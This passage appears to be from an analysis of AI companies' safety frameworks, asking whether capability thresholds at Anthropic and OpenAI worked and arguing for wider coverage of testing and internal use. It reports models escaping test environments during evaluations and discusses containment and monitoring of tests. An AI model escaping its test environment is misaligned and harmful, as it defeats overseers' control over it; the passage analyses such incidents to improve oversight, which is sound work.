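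Anthropic is also trying out a rule that it will wait 14 days before letting a significantly more capable model help improve later ones. Lifland estimates that if Anthropic followed this rule throughout the period in which AI takes over AI research, the full automation of that research would come about two weeks later, and that of nearly all office work about four weeks later. These forecasts are uncertain and come from a single model, but they suggest that a short limit on how a company uses its weights can matter more than a longer delay in training new models.

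### Did the thresholds work?

Opus 4 and Astra are the best evidence that the frameworks affected what companies did. In both cases the company acted on a suspicion that its model had reached a threshold. Anthropic had safeguards ready for Opus 4 because it had written down the requirements for the next level well in advance. OpenAI told the public within a day that Astra, an unreleased model, might have reached the most dangerous level it had defined. Without a predefined threshold, OpenAI's leaders would have had to argue from scratch about whether the results were bad enough to mention, while under commercial pressure.

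It is harder to say how much credit the thresholds deserve. OpenAI was already slowing down because of Hugging Face, and Anthropic's delay in November shows that a company may act when no threshold has been crossed. The thresholds also didn't remove the need for judgment. Both decisions depended on what experts were willing to rule out, and Lifland doubts that anyone can avoid such contested calls while the science of risk assessment is so immature.

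The other reading is that the rules took effect too late. The July incident happened during a test, with a model that no customer would have used. OpenAI had identified the danger, and its rule on misaligned models applied to GPT-5.6 Sol, but the rule required a safeguard only before large-scale internal deployment, which probably does not include a test run.

CyberScoop reports that models from Anthropic, Google and Meta also escaped test environments that summer. In Meta's case, the article on Rep. Lieu's website says an outside testing company had made a setup error. A rule that covered only the developer's own computers would therefore not have applied.

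The frameworks did cover the period before release. Anthropic's 2023 policy called for tests during training, and OpenAI's Critical level has always restricted development. But both companies treated tests mainly as a way to discover a danger that would arrive later, through theft, misuse or release. They gave little thought to what an agent might do during the test. Moving all the attention to training and testing would also be a mistake, because the espionage campaign took place entirely after release.

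The second reading seems stronger for the Hugging Face incident. If it is right, the frameworks need wider coverage more than new thresholds. By OpenAI's own estimate, better monitoring of the tests would probably have helped, whatever the research model's rating. Amodei now wants the law to require a risk assessment whenever a company starts training a new frontier model or using one internally. He would also let the government block both training and release when a model reaches certain capabilities without matching safeguards. Lifland supports the risk assessments but would rather limit the computing power companies can use for AI research, which would restrict experiments on existing models as well as new training runs.

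Wider coverage also has to keep up with better elicitation. Evaluators get closer to a model's real limits by removing its safeguards, giving it tools and letting it run longer, but each of these also gives the model more opportunity to do harm during the test. A test environment that contains a model at a small token budget may not contain it at a larger one, so evaluators need to recheck containment each time they raise the budget.
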